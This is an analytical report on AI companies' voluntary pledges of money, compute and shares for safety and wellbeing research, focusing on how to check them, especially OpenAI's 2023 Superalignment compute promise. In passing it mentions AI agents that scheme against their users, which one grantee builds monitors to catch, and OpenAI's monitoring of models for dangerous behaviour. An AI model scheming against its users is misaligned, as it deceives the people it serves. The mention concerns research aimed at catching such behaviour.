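# Voluntary company funding for AI safety and wellbeing research: what it has produced and how to assess it

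## What companies have pledged, and what prompted it

A research pledge is a company's public promise of money, computing power, shares or access for research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) or its effects on users. No law requires such a pledge, and the company faces no penalty for breaking it. The best-known pledges come from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. They range from €500,000 for work on young people's safety to hundreds of millions of dollars.

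Several of these announcements came at awkward moments for the company, one during a lawsuit over a teenager's death. Critics conclude that the companies are buying goodwill. The companies reply that they need answers they cannot find alone. Both could be right, and it is hard to tell partly because "funding" covers very different things.

### What counts as a pledge

The simplest form of funding is the external grant, which a company gives to researchers it does not employ. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) offered up to $2 million in total and drew more than 1,000 applications between 1 and 19 December. OpenAI's *EMEA Youth & Wellbeing Grant* (2026) set aside €500,000 for organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and charities could spend it on practical work, such as AI lessons for parents, as well as research. OpenAI's *Funding grants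 for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) offered $5 million for studies of people aged 13 to 17, with up to $1 million per project.

In a pooled fund, several donors contribute money and someone else usually picks the projects. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes one example, a $7.5 million contribution to The Alignment Project. (Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want them to pursue.) The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, set up the fund. OpenAI contributed about £5.6 million of a total above £27 million. OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety* describes a $2 million contribution to a research network under an international coalition on children's rights.

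Other pledges consist of compute, the computing power that researchers use to train, run and study AI models. In the largest, the chipmaker Nvidia promised British academic labs $50 million worth a year for five years, as The News International reported in *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources* (2026). Some companies pledge model credits, which let a lab use the donor's own product for free. Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic's contribution of up to £200 million would come as credits, compute, model access and technical support, not cash. A credit probably costs the donor less than its face value. Companies can also pledge compute to their own staff. In 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to in-house safety research.

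The value of a share endowment depends on the value of the company. Under Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), 5% of the company's shares would go to a new fund if stockholders approve. Research is only one of the things the fund might pay for.

Access to models or data can be more useful to a scientist than money. Anthropic offered cash, model access and technical help in its $5 million programme for evaluations of users' wellbeing. Records of how people use a chatbot are harder to get. In *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms*, Matias and Epps (2025) argued that these records would help mental health research more than anything else OpenAI could give, and that the company was withholding them.

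The term does not cover general support for science. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI's NextGenAI programme would give academics $50 million in funding, compute and credits, but it was not for safety research.

The subject of the research matters as much as the form of the gift. Research on catastrophic risk concerns harm on a vast scale, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI system that its makers can no longer control. Much of it needs only models, compute and mathematics; The Alignment Project funds work in computational complexity theory and cryptography, among other fields. Wellbeing research studies how using AI affects people's mental health, relationships and development, and it needs human participants, clinicians and time. Families are already suing over chatbots and suicide, so a company has more to gain or lose in court from wellbeing research than from research on catastrophes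 that have not happened and so have no plaintiffs.

OpenAI Group PBC, the business that sells ChatGPT, is controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, which runs its own programmes in fields such as the life sciences and "AI resilience". OpenAI states that the business pays for the teen grants. Adding the foundation's giving to the company's would overstate what the company gave up. Anthropic's share fund is hard to classify because Anthropic will own it outright and chose not to set it up as a separate charity.

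### The main pledges from 2023 to November 2026

The last column holds events that came shortly before each announcement, or that were close at hand. They need not have caused it.

| Date | Company | Sum | Purpose | Surrounding events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI | 20% of the compute it had secured, over four years | In-house research on controlling AI smarter than people | Chief executive Sam Altman's testimony to the US Senate in May |
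| October 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropists | Over $10 million | AI Safety Fund, for outside research on advanced models | The UK's AI Safety Summit was a week away |
| 1 December 2025 | OpenAI | Up to $2 million | AI and mental health | OpenAI's court filing of 25 November over a teenager's death |
| 28 January 2026 | OpenAI | €500,000 | Youth safety and wellbeing | European regulators were deciding whether OpenAI must open data to researchers |
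| February 2026 | OpenAI | $7.5 million | The Alignment Project | The fund's grant round was already under way |
| 10 June 2026 | Anthropic | $200 million | Policies for AI's economic effects | Plans for a stock-market listing; debate about job losses |
| August 2026 | Anthropic | $5 million | Open-source wellbeing evaluations | Continuing criticism of chatbots as companions |
| 8 September 2026 | OpenAI | $5 million | Teen development | Launch of ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August |
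| 14 October 2026 | Nvidia | $250 million in compute over five years | Safety and security of AI agents | Months of debate about cyberattacks by AI agents |
| 18 October 2026 | Anthropic | 5% of shares, if stockholders approve | Public benefit, including but not limited to research | Approaching stock-market listing |
| 24 October 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Up to £200 million in credits, compute, access and support | UK AI Biosecurity Lab | Nvidia's pledge ten days earlier; the UK Budget was four days away |
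| 12 November 2026 | OpenAI | $2 million | Children's safety | OpenAI signed a charter at the Paris Peace Forum that week; an EU Kids Act was in development |

OpenAI's four pledges on young people and mental health total $9 million plus €500,000. Some other pledges are larger, but two of the largest, Nvidia's and the one for the biosecurity lab, are not cash.

### Anthropic's $200 million for economic research

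The largest cash pledge concerns people's livelihoods, so it is at the edge of safety research. On 10 June 2026, Anthropic committed $200 million to an Economic Futures Research Fund for outside studies of how to prepare society for AI's economic effects. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact*, found few details available that day. The company published the pledge alongside proposals for how the US government should respond if unemployment, then 4.3%, reached 5%, 10% or an unprecedented level.

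Anthropic published the details six weeks later in *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026). The fund gives priority to five subjects: how employers introduce AI at work, how workers retrain and change jobs, income support for people whom AI displaces, ways to give workers a stake in AI's profits before disruption, and public investment, including guaranteed jobs. Anthropic wants ambitious pilots and large randomised trials, in which researchers decide by chance who receives a programme and compare them with those who don't. One idea is a "fire drill" in which a state rapidly expands selected training schemes for job seekers and researchers study how well the schemes cope.

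Most grants should be between $5 million and $30 million, and the fund will not directly finance anything below $1 million. At those typical sizes, $200 million would pay for roughly seven to forty projects. OpenAI's entire mental health programme is too small to cover even one of them. Only institutions can apply, which rules out most of what an economist working alone might propose. Anthropic says it learned from a smaller programme, launched a year earlier, that it struggles to manage many small grants at once.

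The agenda invites comparisons of taxes on corporate profits, capital gains and computing power, some of which Anthropic would presumably have to pay. That is mild evidence that the fund is not just for show, though which proposals win funding will be a better test than which topics are listed. DeVaan, who has studied the giving of the very rich, objects to the arrangement whatever the topics, telling Fortune (2026) that "the fox can't guard the henhouse". In DeVaan's view, the public should decide what an AI company owes it, and governments should do their own research on AI's harms and benefits.

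Huamani's report alone mentions four events that might have prompted the pledge. Anthropic and OpenAI had both recently announced moves toward selling shares to the public. Two days before the pledge, OpenAI had published goals about sharing AI's gains. Altman had met Senator Bernie Sanders about a public stake in AI companies. And on the day of the announcement, President Trump told reporters that he would soon meet AI executives to discuss "giving back".

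### Whether pledges follow scrutiny

Critics most readily cite the events leading up to the December 2025 grants. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI. Their complaint alleged that the company's monitoring system had flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide by their son, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. OpenAI then announced parental controls and alerts for parents of teenagers in distress, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company responded in court on 25 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes it as calling the death a tragedy that ChatGPT did not cause, and reports its claim that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI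 announced the grants six days after its court response.

Matias and Epps, who round the gap to a week, make this sequence part of their charge of grantwashing, a critics' word for small research grants that improve a company's image without producing useful answers. The closeness of the November and December dates adds little evidence that the case prompted the grants, because a company would struggle to arrange a budget, an application form and reviewers in six days. If the case did prompt them, the likelier cause is the lawsuit itself, which was then three months old.

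The teen grants, by contrast, followed a product launch. OpenAI published *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* on 18 August 2026, three weeks before the call for research. The company sets its own launch dates, so the timing looks planned. The worry is that OpenAI released a product for teenagers before funding research on how such products affect them. It planned to choose the grantees by 13 November and asked them for a first update in early 2027, at least four months after the launch. In the company's defence, teenagers were already using ChatGPT, and the new version is more restrictive. *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (Ortutay, 2026) describes limits on content about suicide, self-harm and romance. Waiting for the research would have left teenagers with fewer protections in the meantime.

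Other pledges in the table follow "scrutiny" only if the word is defined broadly. trend.at's *Nvidia fördert KI-Sicherheitsforschung in UK* (2026) presents Nvidia's pledge against a background of months of public argument about cyberattacks by AI agents. Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, presents Anthropic's pledge of shares against a coming stock-market listing and a worsening public mood. Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) links that gift, which has little to do with user safety, to anger among mathematicians. If lawsuits, listings, summits and public discontent all count as scrutiny, any pledge would fit the pattern.

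Suppose a company comes under scrutiny at random times, once a week on average. The chance of at least one such event in the seven days before any given date is 1 − e<sup>−1</sup>, or about 63%. Over three weeks it is 95%. Most pledges would therefore closely follow scrutiny even if the company chose their dates at random. Now suppose an observer initially thinks a pledge is equally likely to be reactive or planned, and assumes that a reactive pledge always comes within a week of the event. Seeing a pledge within a week of scrutiny should raise the observer's probability that it was reactive from 50% to only about 61%. If scrutiny came once a month on average, that probability would rise to about 83%.

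The weekly rate is an assumption, but it seems plausible for OpenAI in late 2025, when the Raine case was in court, other families were making similar accusations, and US and European regulators were looking at chatbots. A better test would fix the list of events and the time window in advance and compare busy months with quiet ones. It would probably be inconclusive, though, because there are only a dozen pledges and hardly any quiet months.

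### Reasons and motives

The companies are fairly open about their self-interest. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that the mental health grants should strengthen its own safety work as well as the wider field. It wants the teen research to inform its products and help answer questions facing regulators. It also scores proposals partly on their relevance to "current public discourse on AI", which suggests that public concern influences which research it funds.

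OpenAI's case for funding outside alignment research is that large labs have an advantage in work that needs frontier models and a lot of compute, but not in many other kinds of research. It also argues that today's dominant methods may fail as systems grow more capable, in which case it would help if outsiders had been working on something else. Anthropic's case for its wellbeing grants starts with the difficulty of measuring whether a response is safe. An answer about dieting may be harmless in itself but dangerous for someone who mentioned an eating disorder twenty messages earlier, so good tests need long conversations and clinicians to judge them. On jobs, Anthropic says in *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026) that it wants to prevent or minimise displacement. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AI's capabilities and safety must improve together.

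These reasons are sensible, but a company that only wanted good press would give them too. Internal records would be better evidence. A budget approval from before the Raine lawsuit would be strong evidence against the view that the funding was reactive, while an email proposing grants as part of a legal defence would strongly support that view. Litigation sometimes makes such records public. Matias and Epps cite a ruling of the D.C. Superior Court that Meta's leaders had pressed the company's own researchers to "amend their research to limit Meta's potential liability" while Meta was publicising $50,000 grants to six outside scientists. That ruling concerns Meta's in-house research, so it is only indirect evidence of why Meta made the grants.

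A company's conduct can also indicate why it funds research. Citing its grants in court or in lobbying, or ending them once press coverage fades, would suggest self-interest. Giving up control of the research would suggest the opposite, because a sponsor that only wants favourable results has reason to keep it. OpenAI left the choice of projects in The Alignment Project to the existing process, and under the charter it signed in November 2026, researchers keep control of their conclusions and findings are published even when they are negative. OpenAI's *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* (2026) had already called for international standards in June, months before that pledge. Even if the company had planned the pledge for months, it may still have had the coming EU law in mind.

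A company's motive for funding research mainly helps predict whether the funding will last, since a company that gives to calm its critics will probably stop once they are calm. Motive is a much weaker guide to the quality of the research. Matias and Epps argue that underfunded studies do damage whether or not OpenAI's leaders intend to obscure the science, and a company that funds research because it fears lawsuits may still pay for excellent work.

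It is better to judge a pledge by what can be checked, and the order of the checks matters. The first is whether the wording gives a clear amount, recipient and deadline, because nobody can verify a promise without them. The next, in order, are whether the company has paid, how the sum compares with what it spends on its products, what terms the researchers accepted, and whether there is any sign that the findings favor the sponsor. These checks should come before tracing what the research produced and who used it, and comparing the result with the scorecards that outside groups publish on company commitments. The last and hardest check is whether anyone is safer, and whether they would have been without the pledge.

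## Working out what was promised

To check a pledge, a reader first has to rewrite it as a statement that could turn out to be false. That takes up to seven details: the amount, the unit, the denominator if the amount is a percentage, the period, the recipient, the start date, and a verifier who can see the company's records and report on them. Announcements rarely supply all seven. A reader can test whether a gap matters by filling it twice, once with the assumption that costs the company least and once with the one that costs it most. If the results are close, the gap is harmless. For OpenAI's 2023 promise of compute, the most expensive version would cost forty times as much as the cheapest.

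A pledge of "up to" an amount sets a maximum but no minimum. OpenAI offered up to $2 million for mental health research in December 2025, and it could have kept that pledge by giving out $200,000. Funders have an honest reason to use this wording, because they can't know how many good proposals will arrive. Until the company announces its awards, the total could be anywhere from zero to $2 million.

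"Committed" doesn't specify how firm a decision is. A chief executive may have announced a plan, a board may have approved a budget, or the company may have signed an agreement with the recipient. Only a signed agreement is likely to give anyone outside the company a claim on the money. A promise may also be conditional, as with Anthropic's promise of 5% of its shares, which depends on a stockholder vote.

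Nvidia's pledge to British labs has a clear yearly schedule, but it is measured in dollars, which makes the amount of computing power less clear. The price of computing power tends to fall, so $50 million should buy more in the fifth year than in the first. The amount also depends on whether Nvidia counts what the chips cost to run or what a customer would pay for them.

If a pledge names a recipient, that recipient can confirm that it received the contribution. For example, the UK AI Security Institute could confirm OpenAI's contribution to The Alignment Project. If a company pledges resources to "safety" in general, there is no recipient to confirm the contribution, and the company can decide afterwards which of its activities counted.

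### The wording of OpenAI's compute pledge

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The team's goal was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promises compute twice. It first dedicates 20% of "the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it commits the same 20% "over the next four years to solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and says OpenAI expected many teams to contribute.

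| Detail | What OpenAI wrote | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | 20% | Whether this was a minimum or a target |
| Unit | "Compute" | Number of chips, electrical power or calculations per second |
| Denominator | What it had "secured to date" | Whether this included capacity under contract but not yet running |
| Period | "The next four years" | How much would come in each year |
| Recipient | "This effort"; "superintelligence alignment" | Whether other teams' work counted |
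| Start date | None, though the announcement is dated 5 July 2023 | When the team could expect its first allocation |
| Verifier | None | Who would know if OpenAI fell short |

Many people thought OpenAI had promised a fifth of all its compute. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes a tweet in which Leike wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount". The South China Morning Post dropped the words "to date", so its sentence could also cover compute OpenAI had yet to acquire. A few weeks later, the host of a podcast from 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, introduced Leike as the head of a project that would get "over 20%" of OpenAI's computational resources. In July 2023 it made little practical difference whether the promise covered only the compute OpenAI already had or also what it would acquire later, but the difference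 grew with every new data centre.

### What each reading would be worth

OpenAI promised a share of the chips it could use on a given day and spread it over a period, but did not explain how to convert that share into an amount of computing over time.

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, quotes a person familiar with the team's work who said that OpenAI never told the team itself whether the promise meant "20% each year for four years", "5% a year for four years", or perhaps 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk of the compute in the fourth.

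Suppose the July 2023 stock could supply 100 units of computing a year, and the pledge is 20 of those units. Spread evenly over four years, that gives alignment research 5 units a year. If OpenAI's total compute triples every year, from 100 units to 300, 900 and 2,700, those 5 units are 5% of the total in the first year, then 1.7%, 0.6% and 0.2%. The table applies the same growth assumption to the other readings.

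| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Units over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of all OpenAI's compute, including new capacity | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 800 |
| A fifth of the 2023 stock, reserved for all four years | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 80 |
| 5% of the 2023 stock each year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 20 |
| 1% of the 2023 stock for three years, then 17% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 20 |

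The assumption of tripling is reasonable. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* puts the company's compute at 0.2 gigawatts of power in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Newer chips also do more computing per watt, and the research group Epoch AI, allowing for this, estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year. At that rate, an even spread would shrink to less than 0.1% of the total by the fourth year.

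OpenAI's power capacity also allows a guess at how much hardware it promised. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, the 0.2 gigawatts was OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2023. If capacity was already tripling yearly, it was nearer 0.12 gigawatts in July, and a fifth of that is about 23 megawatts. Reserving those machines for alignment would have been a serious sacrifice in 2023. By the end of 2025, they would have made up little more than 1% of OpenAI's capacity.

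### What the team received

The Superalignment team lasted about ten months. Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI within days of each other in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team of about 25 and reassigned its remaining members. Later that month, Kahn reported that about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said it never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team drew on the ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra capacity between budgets, but these people said OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

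In April 2026, the New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. In a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*, four people who worked on the team or closely with it said it actually had between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". If the 1–2% is a count of chips, the team's share of computing power was presumably even lower. The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

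Tech Brew compared the New Yorker's figure of 1–2% with the promised "fifth of its computing power", which makes the shortfall look at least tenfold. That comparison is fair only if OpenAI promised a fifth of all its computing power. A better test is the least demanding schedule that gives the team a steady amount, which is 5% of the 2023 stock of computing power each year.

In the table, compute jumps once a year. If it instead tripled smoothly over each year, OpenAI's average compute during the first year was about 1.8 times the July 2023 level, and an even share for the team was about 2.7% of the company's total. If compute quadrupled, the share was 2.3%. The team's 1–2% falls short either way, though not by much at the upper end. The larger problem is that the team stopped existing after ten months. With compute tripling yearly, 1–2% of OpenAI's total over that time comes to between 1.5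 and 3 of the units used above, while the smallest amount the promise could have meant was 20.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, some because they feared losing their shares in the company. The New Yorker's four may include some of the same people, so the two reports may not be independent. But people on a team know whether they can get chips, and Leike wrote publicly on resigning that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". Team members are less likely to know how much compute other teams were using for related work.

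Kahn's sources also disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five said it worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman, Altman returned and the team lost its most influential advocate. Another said it had been there from the start. The second version fits a conversation reported by The New Yorker, in which Leike complained about the lack of compute and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, replied that the commitment had never been realistic. If so, OpenAI announced a figure that at least one of its senior executives thought was unrealistic.

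### OpenAI's reply to the Senate

On 22 July 2024, Brian Schatz and four other US senators wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of "its computing resources to research on AI safety" and, if not, what percentage it was dedicating. Their wording left out "secured to date", which made the promise larger, and replaced superintelligence alignment with AI safety, which made it easier to keep.

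OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied the following week. He restored the 2023 limit, describing a commitment of "at least 20 percent of the computing resources we had secured", but replaced the four years with "a multi-year period". He wrote that the commitment had from the start covered safety work by any team in the company, and that OpenAI continued to uphold it. He gave no figure for what OpenAI had spent so far. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* then repeated the larger version of the promise, 20% of OpenAI's "computing resources", without the 2023 limit.

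Kwon had a point about the team. OpenAI had written in 2023 that many teams would contribute. Three weeks after the announcement, in the podcast interview *24 – Superalignment with Jan Leike* (AXRP, 2023), Leike first said the compute was for "this effort", then rephrased this as the effort of aligning superintelligence. The original promise is probably best read as compute for a particular problem, whoever worked on it.

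The original wording gives much less support to the reading that the 20% was for all safety work. OpenAI had described the new team's work as additional to what it was already doing on the safety of ChatGPT and on misuse, bias and disinformation. If compute for testing the next version of ChatGPT counted toward the 20%, OpenAI could have kept its promise without doing anything new. Kwon's letter broadened the purpose of the compute from one problem to a whole department's worth of activities, and neither the senators nor anyone else outside the company had the records needed to challenge the change.

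The senators might have got a more useful answer if they had asked more specifically how much compute OpenAI had secured by 5 July 2023, and how much each team had used for superintelligence alignment each quarter since then.

### Evidence since the reply

Several of the people involved testified under oath in spring 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes Altman rejecting the claim that OpenAI and Microsoft had tried to "steal a charity". Sutskever testified that the Superalignment team had been doing OpenAI's most important work "for the long term", according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. The press does not seem to have reported a sworn figure for the team's compute, so the full transcripts are the obvious place to look for one. The jury sided with OpenAI and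 the judge dismissed Musk's claims, as KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports. That outcome does not settle what happened to the 20%, because the case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its origins as a charity.

OpenAI does not appear to have published an accounting of the pledge. It has since published a different 20% figure that could easily be confused with the pledge. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated systems that watch the company's models for dangerous behaviour during training and testing. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference (the computing a model needs to produce its output) being monitored. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* shortened this to "a 20% compute overhead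 on safety monitoring". The figure is relative only to the compute that OpenAI monitors, which could be a small part of its total, and the company did not connect it to its 2023 promise.

Even so, the monitoring figure shows how little OpenAI's company-wide reading might require. The smallest version of the pledge is 20 units over four years, and the company should have about 2,700 units in the fourth year, which began in July 2026. OpenAI could therefore do nothing for three years and still meet the pledge by using 0.7% of its compute for safety in the fourth. Monitoring alone would be enough if the monitored inference made up about 4% of the company's compute that year. These numbers depend on the tripling continuing, but the conclusion would hold even if they were quite wrong. On Kwon's reading, OpenAI has probably kept the promise already or will keep it with almost no deliberate effort.

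OpenAI could find out. The Next Web also reports that the company published figures showing that the share of its chips going to its most advanced class of models fell by 59.2% in one week of August 2026. Sorting compute by purpose is harder than sorting it by model, because a single experiment can serve both safety and product development. But a company that tracks its chips this closely could publish an estimate and explain what it counted.

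### Which versions of the promise OpenAI broke

Evidence about delivery can show which versions of the promise OpenAI failed to keep, but not what its leaders meant in July 2023. If the former staff are right, OpenAI broke every version in which the compute was for the Superalignment team. By their account, the team never had a fifth of the 2023 stock, let alone a fifth of everything, and it got less than an even yearly share while it existed. OpenAI disbanded the team in its first year, which ruled out any plan to give it most of the compute in the fourth.

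Back-loading the computing could have made sense. OpenAI planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use "vast amounts of compute" to run it at scale, which would take far more computing at the end than at the beginning. But if this was the plan, someone should have told the team, and it is hard to see why OpenAI would have refused the team's requests for extra chips when the team was using so little.

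If the promise covered superintelligence alignment work anywhere in the company, or safety work of any kind, public evidence isn't enough to tell whether OpenAI has kept it. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much compute other teams used, and the four years run until July 2027. The Superalignment Fast Grants, which OpenAI gave to outside researchers, don't show that it kept the promise either, because they were money and the promise was for compute.

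So OpenAI seems to have broken the pledge as its own researchers understood it, though it may still fulfill a reading it can defend from the text. The researchers' reading deserves more weight in judging the company because they made decisions based on it. Leike told the New Yorker that the pledge had been "a pretty effective retention tool".

One more sentence in the announcement would have prevented most of this:

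> From 1 October 2023 to 30 June 2027, the Superalignment team or its successor will be able to use one-fifth of the computing power, measured in calculations per second, that OpenAI was running on 5 July 2023. An outside auditor will publish the share each year.

With that sentence in place, the team could have taken its complaint to the auditor by early 2024. Kwon could not have broadened the promise to cover other recipients, and the senators would have had a figure to quote. The auditor could publish a percentage without revealing OpenAI's total compute, which the company might reasonably want to keep from competitors. Researchers have recommended similar precision for the commitments that governments broker with AI companies.

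The drawback is that a company facing an audit may promise less. If OpenAI's executives had needed to plan how to keep their promise, they might have offered the team 2%. The announcement would have been less impressive, but people deciding whether to join the team, or to stay at OpenAI because of it, would have known what they were being offered.

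## Checking whether the money was paid

Only people inside OpenAI could measure how much compute the Superalignment team received. Money is easier to track, because the intended recipients know whether they received it. But a grant goes through several stages before a researcher is paid, and a company can describe any of them in words that suggest the money has already been paid.

The funder calls for proposals, selects some of them, signs a contract with each winner's institution, and pays, often in instalments. The researchers then report what they found. "Awarded" usually means that a proposal was selected. The winner can still reject the contract, and the funder can stop paying after the first instalment.

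The best evidence of payment comes from recipients. For example, the University of Washington's *UW Researchers Collaborate on AI Chatbot Safety* (2026) names the donor (Google), the sum ($100,000) and a researcher leading the project (Emily Tseng). Universities often announce grants, so a ten-minute search of their news pages for a company's name is worthwhile. If the donor is a US charity, its tax returns are another source, but they come late. In March 2026, the latest return from OpenAI's nonprofit covered 2024. Companies don't have to publish a list of the grants they make.

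### A ledger, and the AI Safety Fund

The ledger below has one line for each stage. The right-hand column shows the entries for the AI Safety Fund, which a reader can replace with those for any other pledge. An empty line means that nobody has published the information, not that the amount was zero.

| Stage | What to write down | AI Safety Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Date and sum | October 2023, over $10 million |
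| Call | Date and number of applications | First round by invitation; calls in late 2024 drew over 100 proposals |
| Selection | Names and individual sums | First round under way in April 2024; 11 more grantees named in December 2025, without individual sums |
| Contract | Date, and who signed | |
| Disbursement | Total received, and who confirms it | More than $5 million to the 11 grantees by 11 December 2025, according to the fund's manager |
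| Report | Papers or data that credit the funder | Promised for the fund's website |

Two numbers summarise a ledger. The delay is the time from the announcement to the first confirmed payment. The traced share is the fraction of the pledged money that named recipients have received.

The AI Safety Fund's first grants probably reached researchers between six and 13 months after the fund was announced. The fund is part of a project of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In April 2024, six months after the announcement, the Forum wrote in *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* that the first grants were "being awarded" and promised to name the recipients in July. The next news item about the fund listed on the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page is a grantmaking update from November 2024.

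The Frontier Model Forum took 26 months to publish a total for a group of named grantees, in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The grantees included Apollo Research, which was building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme against their users, and Morgan State University, which was comparing people's cybersecurity work with and without AI. The average grant was about half a million dollars.

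The Forum announced the second round's grantees about a year after the calls for proposals. The researchers may have had the money for some of that time, since the Forum wrote that they "have received" it. But a slow process is a particular problem for this fund, which said in 2024 that it would pay only for research on models already in use. If a team designed a study around the best model of late 2024, that model was out of date by the time the Forum announced the grant.

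The 11 grants account for about half of the fund. The published totals are minimums, "over $10 million" for the fund and "more than $5 million" for the grants. If the fund is less than $11 million and the grants total less than $6 million, the grants make up between 45% and 60% of the fund. The rest must have gone to the first round and running costs, or still be in the fund. The Forum's announcements of the two rounds don't include a total for the first. In August 2026, almost three years after the launch, the Forum described plans for the "remaining funds" without saying how much was left.

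Even a complete list of grants would not show that each company had paid, because the donors also include charitable foundations, such as the Packard Foundation, and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Forum doesn't say how much each donor gave. If the four companies together gave $5 million of the $10 million, they would have paid an average of $1.25 million each, and any of them could still truthfully say it supported a $10 million fund.

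The fund also no longer has an outside administrator. The Meridian Institute ran it at first, and the Forum stressed that Meridian was independent. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over. This means the companies' own association now manages money meant for independent tests of their models. Someone had to replace Meridian, and nothing suggests that the companies wanted it to close. But the donors could have looked for another outside administrator, and anyone who valued the fund because its managers were independent should value it less now.

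The fund's purpose also narrowed. In 2024, it planned open calls across three broad areas of research. The Forum now intends to spend its remaining money on "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks". That may be a sensible use of a small balance, but it gives the Forum more say over which questions researchers study.

Still, the AI Safety Fund has one of the better records among the pledges here, because an outsider can ask 11 named organisations what each received.

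### The recent grants

The ledgers for most of the newer programmes are emptier, in some cases simply because the programmes are young.

| Programme | Sum pledged | Last stage known | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, mental health | Up to $2 million | Winners notified by 28 January 2026 | Names, number of grants and total |
| OpenAI, youth wellbeing in Europe, the Middle East and Africa | €500,000 | Finalists selected by April 2026 | Which finalists received money |
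| OpenAI, economic and social policy | $1 million, plus up to $1 million in credits | 14 winning projects announced in August 2026 | Payment and use of credits |
| Anthropic, wellbeing evaluations | $5 million | Invitations to submit full proposals due by 5 October 2026 | Final selection |
| OpenAI, teen development | $5 million | Winners due to hear by 13 November 2026 | Names, then progress updates in early 2027 |

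OpenAI's mental health programme is the most troubling, because it has had the most time. OpenAI (2025) published an application form with the call that set grants at between $5,000 and $100,000. Spending the full $2 million would take at least 20 grants, and 20 winners among 1,000 applicants would be a success rate of 2%. But the number of winners isn't public. Seven months after OpenAI notified the winners, its announcement still didn't include their names or the total awarded.

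OpenAI has published the recipients of some of its grants. In *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*, Chalfant (2026) reported that the recipients of its policy grants included the American Enterprise Institute and the Nuclear Threat Initiative. OpenAI also disclosed the total amount and said there were more than 400 applicants. Think tanks usually welcome publicity, but someone who studies suicide might prefer to avoid it, so there could be a good reason to withhold names. There is less reason to withhold the total amount, because it wouldn't identify anyone.

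The word "finalists" in OpenAI's update on its youth grants is ambiguous too. OpenAI said that if it hadn't contacted an applicant, their project had missed "the final round". That could mean that the finalists had won, or that they still had to get through one more round of selection.

It would be unfair to mark either of the autumn 2026 programmes as late. Anthropic promised only to tell applicants by 5 October whether they could submit a full proposal, and it gave no date for choosing grantees. Its announcement named no grantees as of 20 November. Vota (2026), in *Apply Now*, put the typical grant at $500,000 to $1.5 million. At that size the programme would fund three to ten teams, few enough for Anthropic to name in a paragraph.

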